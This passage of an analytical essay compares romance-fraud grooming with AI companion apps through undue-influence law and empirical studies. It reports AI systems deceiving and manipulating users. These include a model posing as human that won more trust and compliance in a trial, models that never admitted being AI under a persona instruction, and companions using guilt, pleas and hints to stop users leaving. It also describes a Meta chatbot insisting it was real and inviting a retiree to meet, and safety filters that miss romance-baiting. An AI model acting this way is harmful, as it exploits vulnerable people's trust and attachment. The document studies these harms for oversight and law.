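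Carter thinks this explains why common advice on fraud fails. The advice warns about strangers who ask for money unexpectedly, but by the time a romance fraudster asks, they are no longer a stranger and have spent a long time leading up to the request. Some victims offer the money themselves and believe the idea was theirs. Lord Nicholls made a similar point about undue influence in Etridge, saying that abuse of a relationship may involve no visible act of persuasion.

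Her evidence is limited because she chose extracts that seemed representative and did not compare them with messages between sincere couples. Some of the patterns she identifies, such as praising a partner and hoping for loyalty in return, must be common in both. An analyst who knows that the writer is a criminal can also read a manipulative purpose into almost any sentence.

In her strongest examples, a later message builds on an earlier one. Dan's remarks about wealth, for instance, are hard to interpret on their own but much easier to understand when read after his accusation that Peggy valued money above love.

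### The overlap with psychological abuse

Carter also noticed similarities between romance fraud and coercive control, the pattern of domination that English law treats as a crime between partners and family members. The criminologists Cassandra Cross, Molly Dragiewicz and Kelly Richards had examined this overlap in 2018 by looking for nine types of psychological abuse, taken from research on domestic violence, in the accounts of 21 fraud victims. Lazarus and colleagues report that the criminologists found eight of them, including isolation, degradation, economic abuse, emotional withdrawal and love that the victim had to earn.

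The study does not show how common each type is, and researchers who start with a list of abuses are likely to find some of them. It is still useful for a definition because it describes what the fraudster does wrong apart from lying about his identity. For example, falling silent until the victim pays would be abusive even if he had used his real name and photograph.

The idea of love that has to be earned helps distinguish romance fraud from an ordinary relationship, where affection rises and falls for many reasons. In romance fraud, it often changes in response to whether the victim pays. Pam's fraudster broke up with her when she would not pay, then took her back, and she sent the money. When another victim was reluctant to send gifts, her fraudster sent her red roses, after which she complied. Both fraudsters changed how much affection they showed because the victim had hesitated, though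 one withdrew it and the other increased it. An observer with the whole record could look for that connection without deciding whether any single message was sincere.

### Grooming and courtship before any request

Early grooming is much harder to identify, because the connection between affection and money can appear only after someone has asked for something. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan list twelve things that fraudsters do in the grooming scene, and most are things people in love also do: they tell their life story, find things in common, send gifts and photographs, call each other, talk every day, and plan a future. Only overwhelming displays of affection, isolation from friends and family, and possessive behaviour would worry an outsider, and a new couple can show some overwhelming affection without any bad intent.

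Suppose the widower is writing to two women from the dating site. "Elena" is the fraudster's persona, and Ruth is a retired teacher who likes him. In the first fortnight, both ask about his wife, his old job and his daughter, write each morning, and suggest moving to a messaging app. Their texts could be identical, but Ruth asks about his job because she wants to know him, while the fraudster asks to find out whether he is worth the time.

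Several signs might still separate the two:

- **Speed.** The fraudsters Whitty studied declared their love within a week or two. But some sincere people do that as well, and some fraudsters adapt. Stuart, in Carter's extracts, wrote that he was excited to be taking things slowly.
- **Unequal disclosure.** Victims told Whitty that they had revealed more than they had learned. However, they realised this only when they looked back, and Carter's fraudsters revealed a good deal about themselves, most of it invented.
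- **Avoiding a meeting.** People who meet on dating sites normally try to see each other within weeks, whereas fraudsters always have a reason to wait. Whitty advises online daters to insist on meeting within a month.
- **Secrecy.** A partner who discourages someone from telling friends and family is removing the people most likely to notice a fraud. Privacy is normal early in a romance, though, and Dan's example shows how gently a fraudster can encourage it.

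Avoiding a meeting is the most useful of these signs because it does not depend on how well the fraudster writes. It can still mislead, since soldiers abroad and people with serious illnesses may have honest reasons to delay, and scam compounds can use face-swapping software or a stand-in for a short video call. The sign is useless for a companion app because everyone knows the character cannot meet them in person.

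Before any request is made, the messages can justify suspicion but seldom more. The facts that distinguish Elena from Ruth are mostly outside the conversation: who she is, why she chose the widower, and what she does with his answers. He cannot see any of them. A dating site might discover that the same account is courting forty people, and the fraudster's own records would prove the fraud.

If a definition based on romance fraud treats grooming as building affection in order to use it later, the definition depends on purpose, which can exist before there is any evidence of it. Investigators can often establish a fraudster's purpose afterwards, but it is much less clear what would count as the purpose of a model whose conduct nobody chose.

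### A language model in the fraudster's place

Romance fraudsters already use AI. Gressel and colleagues questioned 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a fraud in which a model ran the whole relationship. The insiders said the main obstacle to this was cost, because the labour of trafficked people was still cheaper.

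The researchers ran a trial to find out whether a model could do the job. They recruited people from a university community and told them the study was about how relationships form online. Each participant texted two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a language model posing as a person. The conversations were friendly, not romantic, and participants learned about the model only at the end. Prada's article about a chatbot in a romance-baiting simulation appears to describe the same experiment, so it does not count as separate evidence.

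Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner suggested that the participant install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment. Participants then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

They trusted the model more than the human overall. If people really trusted the two equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The model also scored higher on emotional trust, sense of connection and reliability, though the difference in reliability could more easily have been chance. When the model asked them to install the app, 46% did, compared with 18% when the human asked.

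The participants' comments suggest why. One said the model was a very good listener and made him feel heard, and another found its company "almost addictive". Participants sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages. When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an apology was enough. Some asked whether it was an AI, and nearly all of those who had doubts decided it was human.

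After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which may also have affected the memories of the victims Whitty interviewed. Some participants may also have partly realised during the trial and not minded, which would make it a weaker test of deception.

The trial leaves much uncertain because it had only 22 people. The rates of 46% and 18% mean that about ten people obeyed the model and four obeyed the human. With those numbers, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test for paired answers only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the model. The model also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

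The human partners were university staff, not fraudsters, and they did the chatting as part of their normal work after six hours of training. They may well have been less attentive than a model that always responds attentively, and less practised than someone who has done this for months in a scam compound. The trial supports the claim that a model can win more trust than a briefly trained amateur, but it does not show that a model would win more than a professional.

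The study also does not show that anyone would have handed over money. Installing a harmless app requires almost no sacrifice, and participants knew they were in a university study, which may have made the suggestion seem safe. Seven days is also a short time for an attachment to form, and the instructions required people to keep talking, whereas many targets of a real fraud would have stopped replying on the first day.

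The researchers also did not vary the model's warmth, so they could not tell whether trust caused the compliance or the model was just better at asking. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o for supporting tasks, and the makers of both have since replaced them with more capable models.

### Why safety filters miss it

Companies that sell access to language models also offer filters that developers can use to catch harmful text. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by a language model. Each conversation covered a week of Hook and Line, and specialists in the crime checked a 40% sample. If a filter flagged any message, the researchers counted the whole conversation as flagged.

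| Filter | Romance-baiting | Tax scams | Online shopping scams | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 2.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filters flagged some of the romance-baiting conversations, but when the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every one was a false alarm. In one, the supposed lover had joked fondly about the other person's awkwardness, and the filter classed it as harassment.

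Two of the filters look mainly for abusive language and, unsurprisingly, missed every type of scam. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams. Those conversations contained threats and urgent demands for payment, which are suspicious in a single message. The romance-baiting conversations contained greetings, sympathy and plans for the future.

It is hard to call this a mistake by the filter. A message asking whether someone slept well is harmless in almost every conversation, and a filter that blocked it would block messages between millions of ordinary couples. The sender's purpose and what comes afterwards make it part of a fraud, and neither is in the message. The test was also somewhat artificial, because a model had written the conversations to include a list of known tactics. Real conversations may contain clearer warning signs or none at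 all.

Safeguards inside the models did no better. Most companies expect their models to disclose that they are AI when someone sincerely asks. The researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five such questions, 20 times each, and none ever disclosed that it was AI. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

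Gressel and colleagues suggest that filters should examine whole conversations for ones that quickly become intimate and then turn to money. That pattern fits what Carter found in the messages and what victims told Whitty. Such a filter would work best for a company that can see the entire relationship. In the compounds, however, a senior fraudster takes over to ask for money, so the company whose model wrote the affectionate messages might have a complete record of the courtship but never see the request.

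## What companion apps do, compared with grooming

The company behind a companion app holds both the affectionate messages and the payment data, so its records have no such gap. Outside researchers can also learn a good deal by installing the app and talking to a character for weeks, which they could not safely do with scammers in a compound. The app's behavior most closely resembles grooming when a user tries to leave.

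### Saying goodbye to a companion

People often say goodbye to an AI companion before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of chat records and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations. The rate exceeded 50% in some of the longest conversations. A farewell gives the companion a last chance to reply before the user leaves.

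To see how apps use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye contained at least one manipulative tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. It was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

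Some of the coding is debatable. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Without that category, the rate would fall to about a quarter. The two coders agreed on nearly every reply, but both had co-written the study. Four exchanges are also too few for a user to become attached to a character, so the audit describes how the apps treat new users, not those who depend on them.

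The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and send a farewell. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange on a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

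| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
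| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics, and the second experiment used a slightly different neutral message.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. Hinting at something left unsaid worked best. It drew 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 14x" more engagement. The multiple is so large partly because almost nobody writes again after a neutral goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer. It also practically requires an answer, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask for it.

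People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity statistically explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people wrote back to complain. Others were polite. When Jessie pretended to grab one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". In three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were leaving.

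Guilt explained none of the effect, which is unsurprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar character. It could matter much more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year, but nobody has run that experiment. De Freitas and colleagues compared 5-minute with 15-minute conversations and found that the hint worked equally well after both. We can't learn much about attachment from such short conversations, but the result does show that the hint can work without it.

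Three of the five tactics made people want to quit the app, but the most effective one, the hint, did not. A deployer worried about losing customers would therefore have a reason to drop the clinging and threatening messages, but not the hint.

### Relationships that last for months

Evidence about people who really are attached comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as well as companion apps.

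Several companions had pushed for a closer relationship. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, was discussing an essay when she noticed that the model had thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and they became a couple. Another woman's character took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed.

The companions also tailored their replies closely to their users. When an autistic man complained about his family, his companion told him that its family had hated it for being autistic too. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. When a woman described quarrels with her boyfriend, her companion reliably told her she was right.

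Many of the companions mixed fiction with the user's own life. A woman travelling alone sent hers a photograph of the place, and it recommended a real restaurant nearby where it had supposedly eaten on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented but still felt less lonely.

Leaving a companion app could be hard. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up reassuring it. A woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam began to doubt the decision while saying goodbye to her companion. Another woman tried to end her relationship with a character that had become insulting and possessive, and it threatened to kill itself.

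The clearest link between a companion's behavior and spending is the case of a woman whose AI boyfriend would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free daily messages making up with it, and then had to pay for more.

These stories cannot show how common this behavior is. The sixteen volunteers, some recruited because they had posted online about their relationships with companions, may have had unusually intense ones. They also chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they studied the companions' messages, not their design. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness.

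SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, ran a more systematic test. Their testers posed as three invented vulnerable users, each on a different product, in sessions of about half an hour over roughly six weeks. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya", who was in an abusive relationship, talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

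Replika began cautiously, then moved towards romance and proposed dates and hotel stays, although the testers had left it in "friend" mode. They report that Mark had not explicitly asked for this shift, but in the exchange that opens their report, he asks Replika to be his girlfriend. It replies that it had thought of asking him the same thing. Requests to subscribe became more frequent when the conversation was most emotional or sexual, and the character's replies did not seem to take them into account.

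The Character.AI therapist assured Maya that everything she told it would stay confidential, even when she described serious danger, and presented itself as enough support. It did not flirt with her. When she stopped writing, the platform sent her reminder emails.

My AI refused romance, referred Anna to trusted adults and did not push the paid version. The testers cannot say how much of the difference between Anna's and Mark's experiences was due to the product, because Anna was underage and Mark was not, and they never tried the same user on two products.

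### The functions of grooming

Stage models describe romance fraud as a sequence, but companion apps can do the same things in a different order. The table therefore compares the two by what each kind of conduct achieves.

| Function | Romance fraud | Companion apps | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised partner | The fraudster invents a life story to suit the victim | The user designs the partner, and the model adds matching experiences | Matched |
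| Accelerated intimacy | Declarations of love within a week or two | Unprompted proposals; Replika's move from friendship to romance | Matched |
| Isolation | Secrecy, and distance from friends and family | Jealousy and claims to understand the user best, but also encouragement to see people | Partly matched |
| Crisis | An emergency that only money can solve | Suicide threats, quarrels and displays of insecurity, seldom tied to a payment | Partly matched |
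| Request | The fraudster asks for money, often a large sum | A sales screen asks for a small sum, sometimes at an emotional moment | Partly matched |
| Retention | Renewed affection, or its withdrawal, when the victim refuses to pay | Pleas, hints and threats when the user leaves; reminder emails | Matched |

The idealised partner is the easiest similarity to see between companion apps and grooming, and the least troubling. A Replika user chooses the partner's face, clothes and personality from a menu, whereas a fraudster has to find out what the victim wants and pretend to be it. The companion's invented experiences are closer to what a fraudster does, because the user didn't ask for them. After one user described his own family, the model generated a backstory in which the companion was autistic and his family hated him for it.

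As evidence of accelerated intimacy, Knox and colleagues also cite a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission accusing Replika of "love bombing", or overwhelming new users with declarations of love and need. The complaint is only an allegation, but it is consistent with the interviews and the BEUC tests. Speed is weaker evidence of bad intent on a companion app than on a dating site, because someone who downloads an app to have a girlfriend may want the relationship to develop quickly.

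The evidence on whether companions isolate users is mixed. One companion suggested that a woman's parents did not understand what a concert meant to her. Another messaged a woman while she was visiting her real boyfriend to say that it "could be better". Knox and colleagues cite a Reddit discussion in which users describe similar jealousy. But the companion of the woman who later wanted to delete her app told her, "You should talk to people", before adding that she would always have it. None of these studies reports a companion telling a user to keep payments secret, which would be a much closer parallel to fraud.

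Companions do create crises, but usually not ones that call for money, as a fraudster's hospital bill does. A character's suicide threat pressures the user to stay, and the company gains only if staying leads to a renewal or a purchase. The quarrels that used up a woman's free messages came closest to linking a crisis to a payment, but the interviews do not show whether anyone intended that link or whether it arose by chance from a moody character and a message limit.

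The request for money is the weakest of the partial matches. No character in the interviews or the tests asked for a large sum. The Replika character seemed to have no information about the subscription prompts, which is almost the reverse of romance fraud, where the fraudster asks for money while posing as the lover. But the character and the subscription prompts are not always clearly separate. *Playing Games with My Heart* found that Replika's avatar appeared behind the subscription screen, and a user may well feel that he is paying for her whether or not she asks.

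Retention is the closest match between companion apps and grooming. It also has the strongest evidence, because the farewell audit counted replies across several products instead of relying on a few people's memories. The occasion differs, though, because romance fraudsters return to grooming when a victim will not pay, while a companion app may send pleading messages to a user who only wants to go to bed.

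Fraudsters also screen their targets, but the interviews and tests don't show whether companion apps do. They found no sign that apps drop users who have little money, but they were not designed to detect this. Only a deployer's own records would show whether it treats richer or lonelier users differently.

### Knowing that the partner is artificial

The most obvious difference is that fraud victims believe in a person who does not exist, while companion app users usually know they are talking to software. Whether they know depends on both the user and the product.

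*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is a Reuters report about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey. He had had a stroke some years earlier, was becoming confused, and was waiting for a dementia screening. He began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, by sending it the single letter T on Facebook Messenger.

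The transcript is only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion, and said he liked it. It replied that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested they meet before going any further, and it proposed a visit. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife and children could not talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

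Meta labelled the messages as AI-generated in a notice at the top of the conversation, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick like the ones Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. The company's internal rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found the same persona still suggesting dates and insisting that it was real.

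So an openly artificial product can leave a user with the same false belief as a romance fraud. The chatbot also went further than most fraudsters would risk, since they promise a meeting and then postpone it. But nobody asked Wongbandue for money, and Meta gained nothing from his journey to New York. The company stood to gain from his continued use of Messenger. Horwitz reports that current and former employees said its rules reflected an emphasis on engagement.

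This means the case doesn't fit exploitative relational influence well. Meta may have benefited from the flirting, but the harm came from an invitation that earned the company nothing. He was plainly charmed, but a thousand words is also very little conversation for forming an attachment. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can deceive a vulnerable person about what it is than that a company exploited his attachment to the chatbot.

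Other users make a subtler mistake. One of the women in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* knew that her companion was software. She asked whether it would find her if it came into the real world, and when it said yes, she concluded that "he probably really did love me". She would have learned nothing new from a label reading "AI", which limits what disclosure rules can achieve. The woman who found the restaurant made neither mistake. She knew the story was made up and took comfort in it, as readers do in novels, so there seems to have been nothing to correct.

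### Small payments and no planner

A fraudster has to get the money before the victim finds out, and can then disappear, whereas a company that sells subscriptions earns most from a relationship that never ends. This difference explains much of the table. Companion apps resemble fraudsters most in building and maintaining a bond, which both businesses need, and least in using crises and large requests, which a fraudster needs because he may have only one chance.

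*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions in online companion communities, finds that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default, without deliberately considering how they might end. Endings that users chose and understood to be final helped them find closure. A fraudster would have no reason to offer such an ending either, but a company could offer one at little cost beyond the lost subscription.

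Small payments also make the influence harder to notice. A fraud victim who has to find £2,500 in an hour and a half knows that something extraordinary is happening, but a widower whose app subscription renews each month does not have to decide anything. The app's affection only has to keep him from cancelling, so he may never have a chance to notice that he is being persuaded. Unlike someone who has wired his savings to a romance fraudster, though, he gets something for his money every month and can leave after any payment.

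These behaviours could have arisen without anyone planning them, through training for engagement or from ordinary training text. Knox and colleagues hypothesise that models may have picked up possessive behaviour from the many jealous lovers in fiction and online forums. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative farewells came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

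*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a companion model can manipulate users without a deployer's instructions to do so. The researchers gave ten language models a description of a companion character to play, with nothing in it about manipulating anyone. A second model played the user and tried to draw out one of 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including control and manipulation. On average, the models behaved harmfully in 10% of conversations when they replied once and in 28% when they replied seven times.

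These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to make the models fail, and the 13 kinds of harm also include things like hate speech. But the experiment does show that a model can become harmful over a few messages without any instruction from the company. Deployers may not choose what their characters say, but they do choose the model, and the models differed widely. Averaged over all conversation lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved harmfully in 4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 43%.

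### When affection becomes a tactic

California's elder abuse statute (Welfare and Institutions Code section 15610.70) lists "use of affection" as a possible tactic of undue influence, but gives no test for distinguishing using affection from merely showing it. The distinction is especially hard to draw for companion apps, because customers are paying for affection.

Suppose the widower decides to cancel his subscription. The character could reply that it has enjoyed hearing about his wife and hopes he has a good spring, and the app could confirm the cancellation. Or the character could write that it is frightened and beg him not to let it forget her, and the app could show a button labeled "Stay". Both replies are affectionate, but only the second tries to change his decision. It appears because he is about to stop paying, presents the character as having a need that only he can meet, and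 earns the company another month's payment if he gives in.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends that a chatbot reply warmly and be honest that it isn't human. It also recommends that the chatbot never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user disengages, or imply that the user is responsible for its needs.

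Timing is the most useful part of this distinction, but it cannot be judged from a single message. A character that tells the widower every night that it will miss him will also say so on the night he cancels, and the words will have nothing to do with the money. An auditor would have to compare what the character says when he tries to cancel with what it says when he is only going to bed. A plea that appears far more often at cancellation is good evidence of a tactic, whether a designer wrote it or a model learned it. The same pattern exposed Pam's fraudster, whose affection came and went with her payments.

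Some information will hurt the user no matter who delivers it. If cancelling erases everything the widower has told the character about his wife, he needs to know that before he decides. The company can tell him in a plain notice and let him download the conversations first. Having a frightened character tell him instead adds no information and makes the fact harder to weigh.

A user may also have asked for the pleading. Knox and colleagues note that Character.AI offers a character called "possessive boyfriend", and someone who picks it has little reason to complain if it sulks when she mentions a party, since she chose a jealous character. The jealousy is no longer just part of the story when the character uses it to argue against a real decision in which the company has a stake, such as deleting the account. The woman whose character threatened suicide knew that it was not a person, but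 the threat still scared her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

Nobody has yet measured how such pleas affect cancellations. The farewell experiments studied people ending a chat, which costs a company far less than a cancelled subscription, and the woman who hesitated over deleting her app is a single case. The experiments suggest that looking only for affection would miss some messages that keep people chatting. "I want to say one more thing" contains hardly any affection, yet it kept people longest and they barely minded it, while the plainly affectionate "I need you" annoyed them. A stranger replies to the first message only out of curiosity, but the widower might reply because he believes the one more thing is about his wife.

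## Outcomes that ordinary motives do not explain

Judges can seldom watch one person influence another, but they can easily see that a labourer has given away his only house. Courts therefore treat a strange outcome as a reason to examine the relationship behind it.

Examining the outcome also limits how widely the doctrine applies. Lord Nicholls relied on this limit in the House of Lords when he refused to presume undue influence every time a child gives a parent a present. A test for AI systems needs the same limit. Without it, every attached user's subscription would be suspect, even though many of these users are happy with what they pay for.

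### From disadvantage to explanation

English judges began asking whether a transaction was to the claimant's "manifest disadvantage" after Lord Scarman introduced the phrase in National Westminster Bank v Morgan (1985). He meant a disadvantage so serious that, unless someone offered another explanation, only undue influence could account for it. Other judges took him to mean that the claimant had ended up worse off. In Bank of Credit and Commerce International v Aboody (1990), the Court of Appeal required even claimants who could prove actual pressure to show manifest disadvantage.

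In *CIBC Mortgages plc v Pitt*, the House of Lords overruled Aboody and held that a victim of undue influence does not have to show any disadvantage. If a man's son bullies him into selling his house at its full market price, the father loses no money, but he has not freely chosen to sell. According to Estates Gazette's account of the case, Mr Pitt wanted to buy shares and put pressure on his wife, and in 1986 the couple borrowed £150,000 against their London home. They fell behind with the payments, and the lender sought possession. Mrs Pitt lost despite the ruling on disadvantage, because the loan looked like an ordinary joint loan and the lender had no reason to suspect her husband.

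In Etridge, Lord Nicholls dropped the phrase "manifest disadvantage" after "judge after judge" had struggled to apply it to wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts. He returned to Lord Justice Lindley's question in Allcard of whether ordinary motives account for the transaction.

California's elder abuse statute requires an unfair result, but that alone is not enough to prove undue influence, because people make bad bargains for many reasons. A man who overpays for a used car, for example, may just be bad at haggling.

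A result can therefore be evidence of influence or the harm that exploitative relational influence requires. Some results are only one of these. A user who abruptly gives up television to talk to a companion every evening has changed his habits in a way that may be hard to explain, but he may be no worse off. Another user may be harmed by spending more than he can afford on a companion, but his spending is easy to explain if he does it for the same reason that people overspend on horses.

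### What users give to an AI system

Lord Nicholls referred to the ordinary motives of ordinary people "in that relationship". A gift that is unremarkable between spouses would be alarming between a client and a solicitor. It is not obvious which relationship should set the standard for companion apps. Buying a coat for a character is odd if the user is a software company's customer, but ordinary if he is the character's lover.

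Neither comparison is quite right. Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's affection and self-interest "run hand-in-hand" because a married couple usually prosper or fail together. A user and a deployer don't share their fortunes in this way, and the money the user spends out of love for the character goes to a company he may not love. His affection explains why he wanted to please the character better than it explains why pleasing it should cost £25.

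An auditor can partly avoid this problem by comparing the user's behavior with his past behavior or with that of similar users, or by comparing what he gave with the value of what he received.

| What the user gives | Useful comparison | A result that would call for explanation | An ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | His past spending, and what other users pay for the same feature | His spending jumps although he receives no new service | A pay rise or a special occasion |
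| Time | His usual bedtime, and how long he stays after saying goodbye | He regularly stays for an hour after trying to leave | Insomnia, or a good conversation |
| Intimate disclosures | What the conversation requires, and what he tells close friends | He reveals his savings or a relative's secrets during a chat about his day | Relief at having someone to confide in |
| Relationships | How often he saw friends and family before | He stops seeing his sister soon after she criticises the app | An old quarrel, or a house move |
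| Major decisions | Plans he made before discussing the subject with the system | He drops a long-held plan within days of the character opposing it | New and accurate information, perhaps from the character |

Money is the easiest of these to compare. Disclosures are the hardest, since nobody has a normal number of secrets.

A user's past behavior is a poor baseline when his life has changed. The widower would probably have spent more on company after his wife died, whether on an app or at the pub. An auditor who compares each month only with the one before may also never notice slow changes.

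Comparing a user with similar users can also mislead. If an app pressures everyone, a user who gives in will look normal. For example, staying up late may be typical on PolyBuzz, which had the most manipulative replies in the farewell audit. The best comparison is with people who are equally attached but have not been exposed to the suspect tactic. A deployer can create such a group by withholding a message that uses the tactic from randomly chosen users.

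Much of a companion's value depends on the user's feelings, but comparing prices can still help show when a user has got a bad deal. Suppose new users pay £10 for a memory feature and the widower pays £30 for the same one, so that the extra £20 buys him nothing. This resembles the sale of a house for less than it is worth, one of the simple cases for which Lord Nicholls thought the term "manifest disadvantage" was apt enough.

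### A sudden run of gifts

Suppose the widower has paid £15 a month for ten months and spent another £40 on extras. Then, in nine days, he buys the character 14 virtual gifts at £25 each. All figures in this example are invented.

| | First ten months | Next nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | £150 | None due |
| Extras and gifts | £40 | £350 |
| Extras and gifts per day | £0.13 | £38.89 |

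In nine days he has spent nearly twice as much as he paid the company in the previous ten months. His daily spending on extras has risen about 300-fold, but that figure overstates the change, because he had spent so little on them before that even one £25 gift in nine days would have been a twentyfold rise.

Suppose also that, of 1,000 subscribers who have used the app as long and as often as he has, eight have ever spent £300 on gifts in a month. That makes him unusual, but some of the eight may be rich. As for value, each gift consists of a message of thanks and a picture that disappears after a day. His £350 would have paid for another 23 months of the subscription.

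All three comparisons suggest that the spending needs an explanation, and there may be a good one. Perhaps his wedding anniversary fell in those nine days, and each gift resembled one he had once given his wife. The auditor could check this against the timing of the purchases. Suppose he bought 11 of the 14 gifts within ten minutes of a message in which the character said it felt forgotten, and those ten-minute periods made up 5% of his time in the app. If the messages had nothing to do with the gifts, the expected number in those periods would be 14 × 0.05, or 0.7.

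The anniversary would then be a poor explanation for most of the gifts. The calculation is still inconclusive, because people tend to buy things in bursts, and he may have prompted some of the messages himself by saying he was thinking of buying something.

The auditor could have concluded little from the sum alone. If the user had moved to a £45 plan and kept it for a year, he would have spent an extra £360, and hardly anyone would have asked why.

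### Losses that never form one transaction

A deployer can also take money so slowly that no payment looks strange. If the widower pays £15 a month for six years, he spends £1,080, but each payment is too small for Lindley's rule to apply. Miss Allcard also made her gifts over several years, but they added up to almost everything she owned.

Adding up the widower's payments does not help much, because ordinary habits also add up to large totals. A £3 coffee every day for six years costs £6,570, and nobody would suspect the café of exploiting its customer. An hour a night with the character comes to 2,190 hours over the same period, but a keen gardener might spend as long gardening.

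An experiment can help explain why a user has not left. Suppose the deployer shows a random half of the users who press "cancel" a plain confirmation, and 60% leave. The other half see a plea from the character, and only 35% leave. If the groups are large, the plea almost certainly caused the difference, keeping about 25 in every 100 users who saw it. Users' ordinary motives cannot explain the gap, because random assignment makes those motives similar in both groups.

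The experiment does not identify those 25 users. Of every 100 users who see the plea, 65 stay, and about 40 of them would have stayed anyway. If the widower is one of the 65, the chance that the plea kept him is about 25 in 65, or 38%, assuming the plea drove nobody away. An English civil claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so the widower would lose if he had no other evidence. Each of the other 64 would lose for the same reason, even though the deployer had kept 25 of the 65 by pleading with them.

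A regulator could act on the group result without identifying anyone. The widower would need evidence from his own history, for example that he had started to cancel four times and changed his mind within minutes of a plea each time.

People can lose touch with their families gradually. A man might put off seeing his daughter one month because he has a cold and the next because of the weather. Neither excuse is suspicious, but if he used to visit every month and has not gone for two years, such excuses are not enough to explain the gap.

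### Grave harm with little gain

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he began using Google's chatbot Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability (O'Brien, 2026), not for undue influence. The father's account of his son's conversations with Gemini remains an allegation.

*Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the man at first used Gemini for shopping, writing and planning trips. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports his family's allegation that Gemini's tone changed after he started using the voice version. Gemini allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for and called him its husband. The suit alleges that he came to believe he had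 to free a sentient AI, and that Gemini directed him towards a violent attack, which did not take place, and then encouraged him to kill himself.

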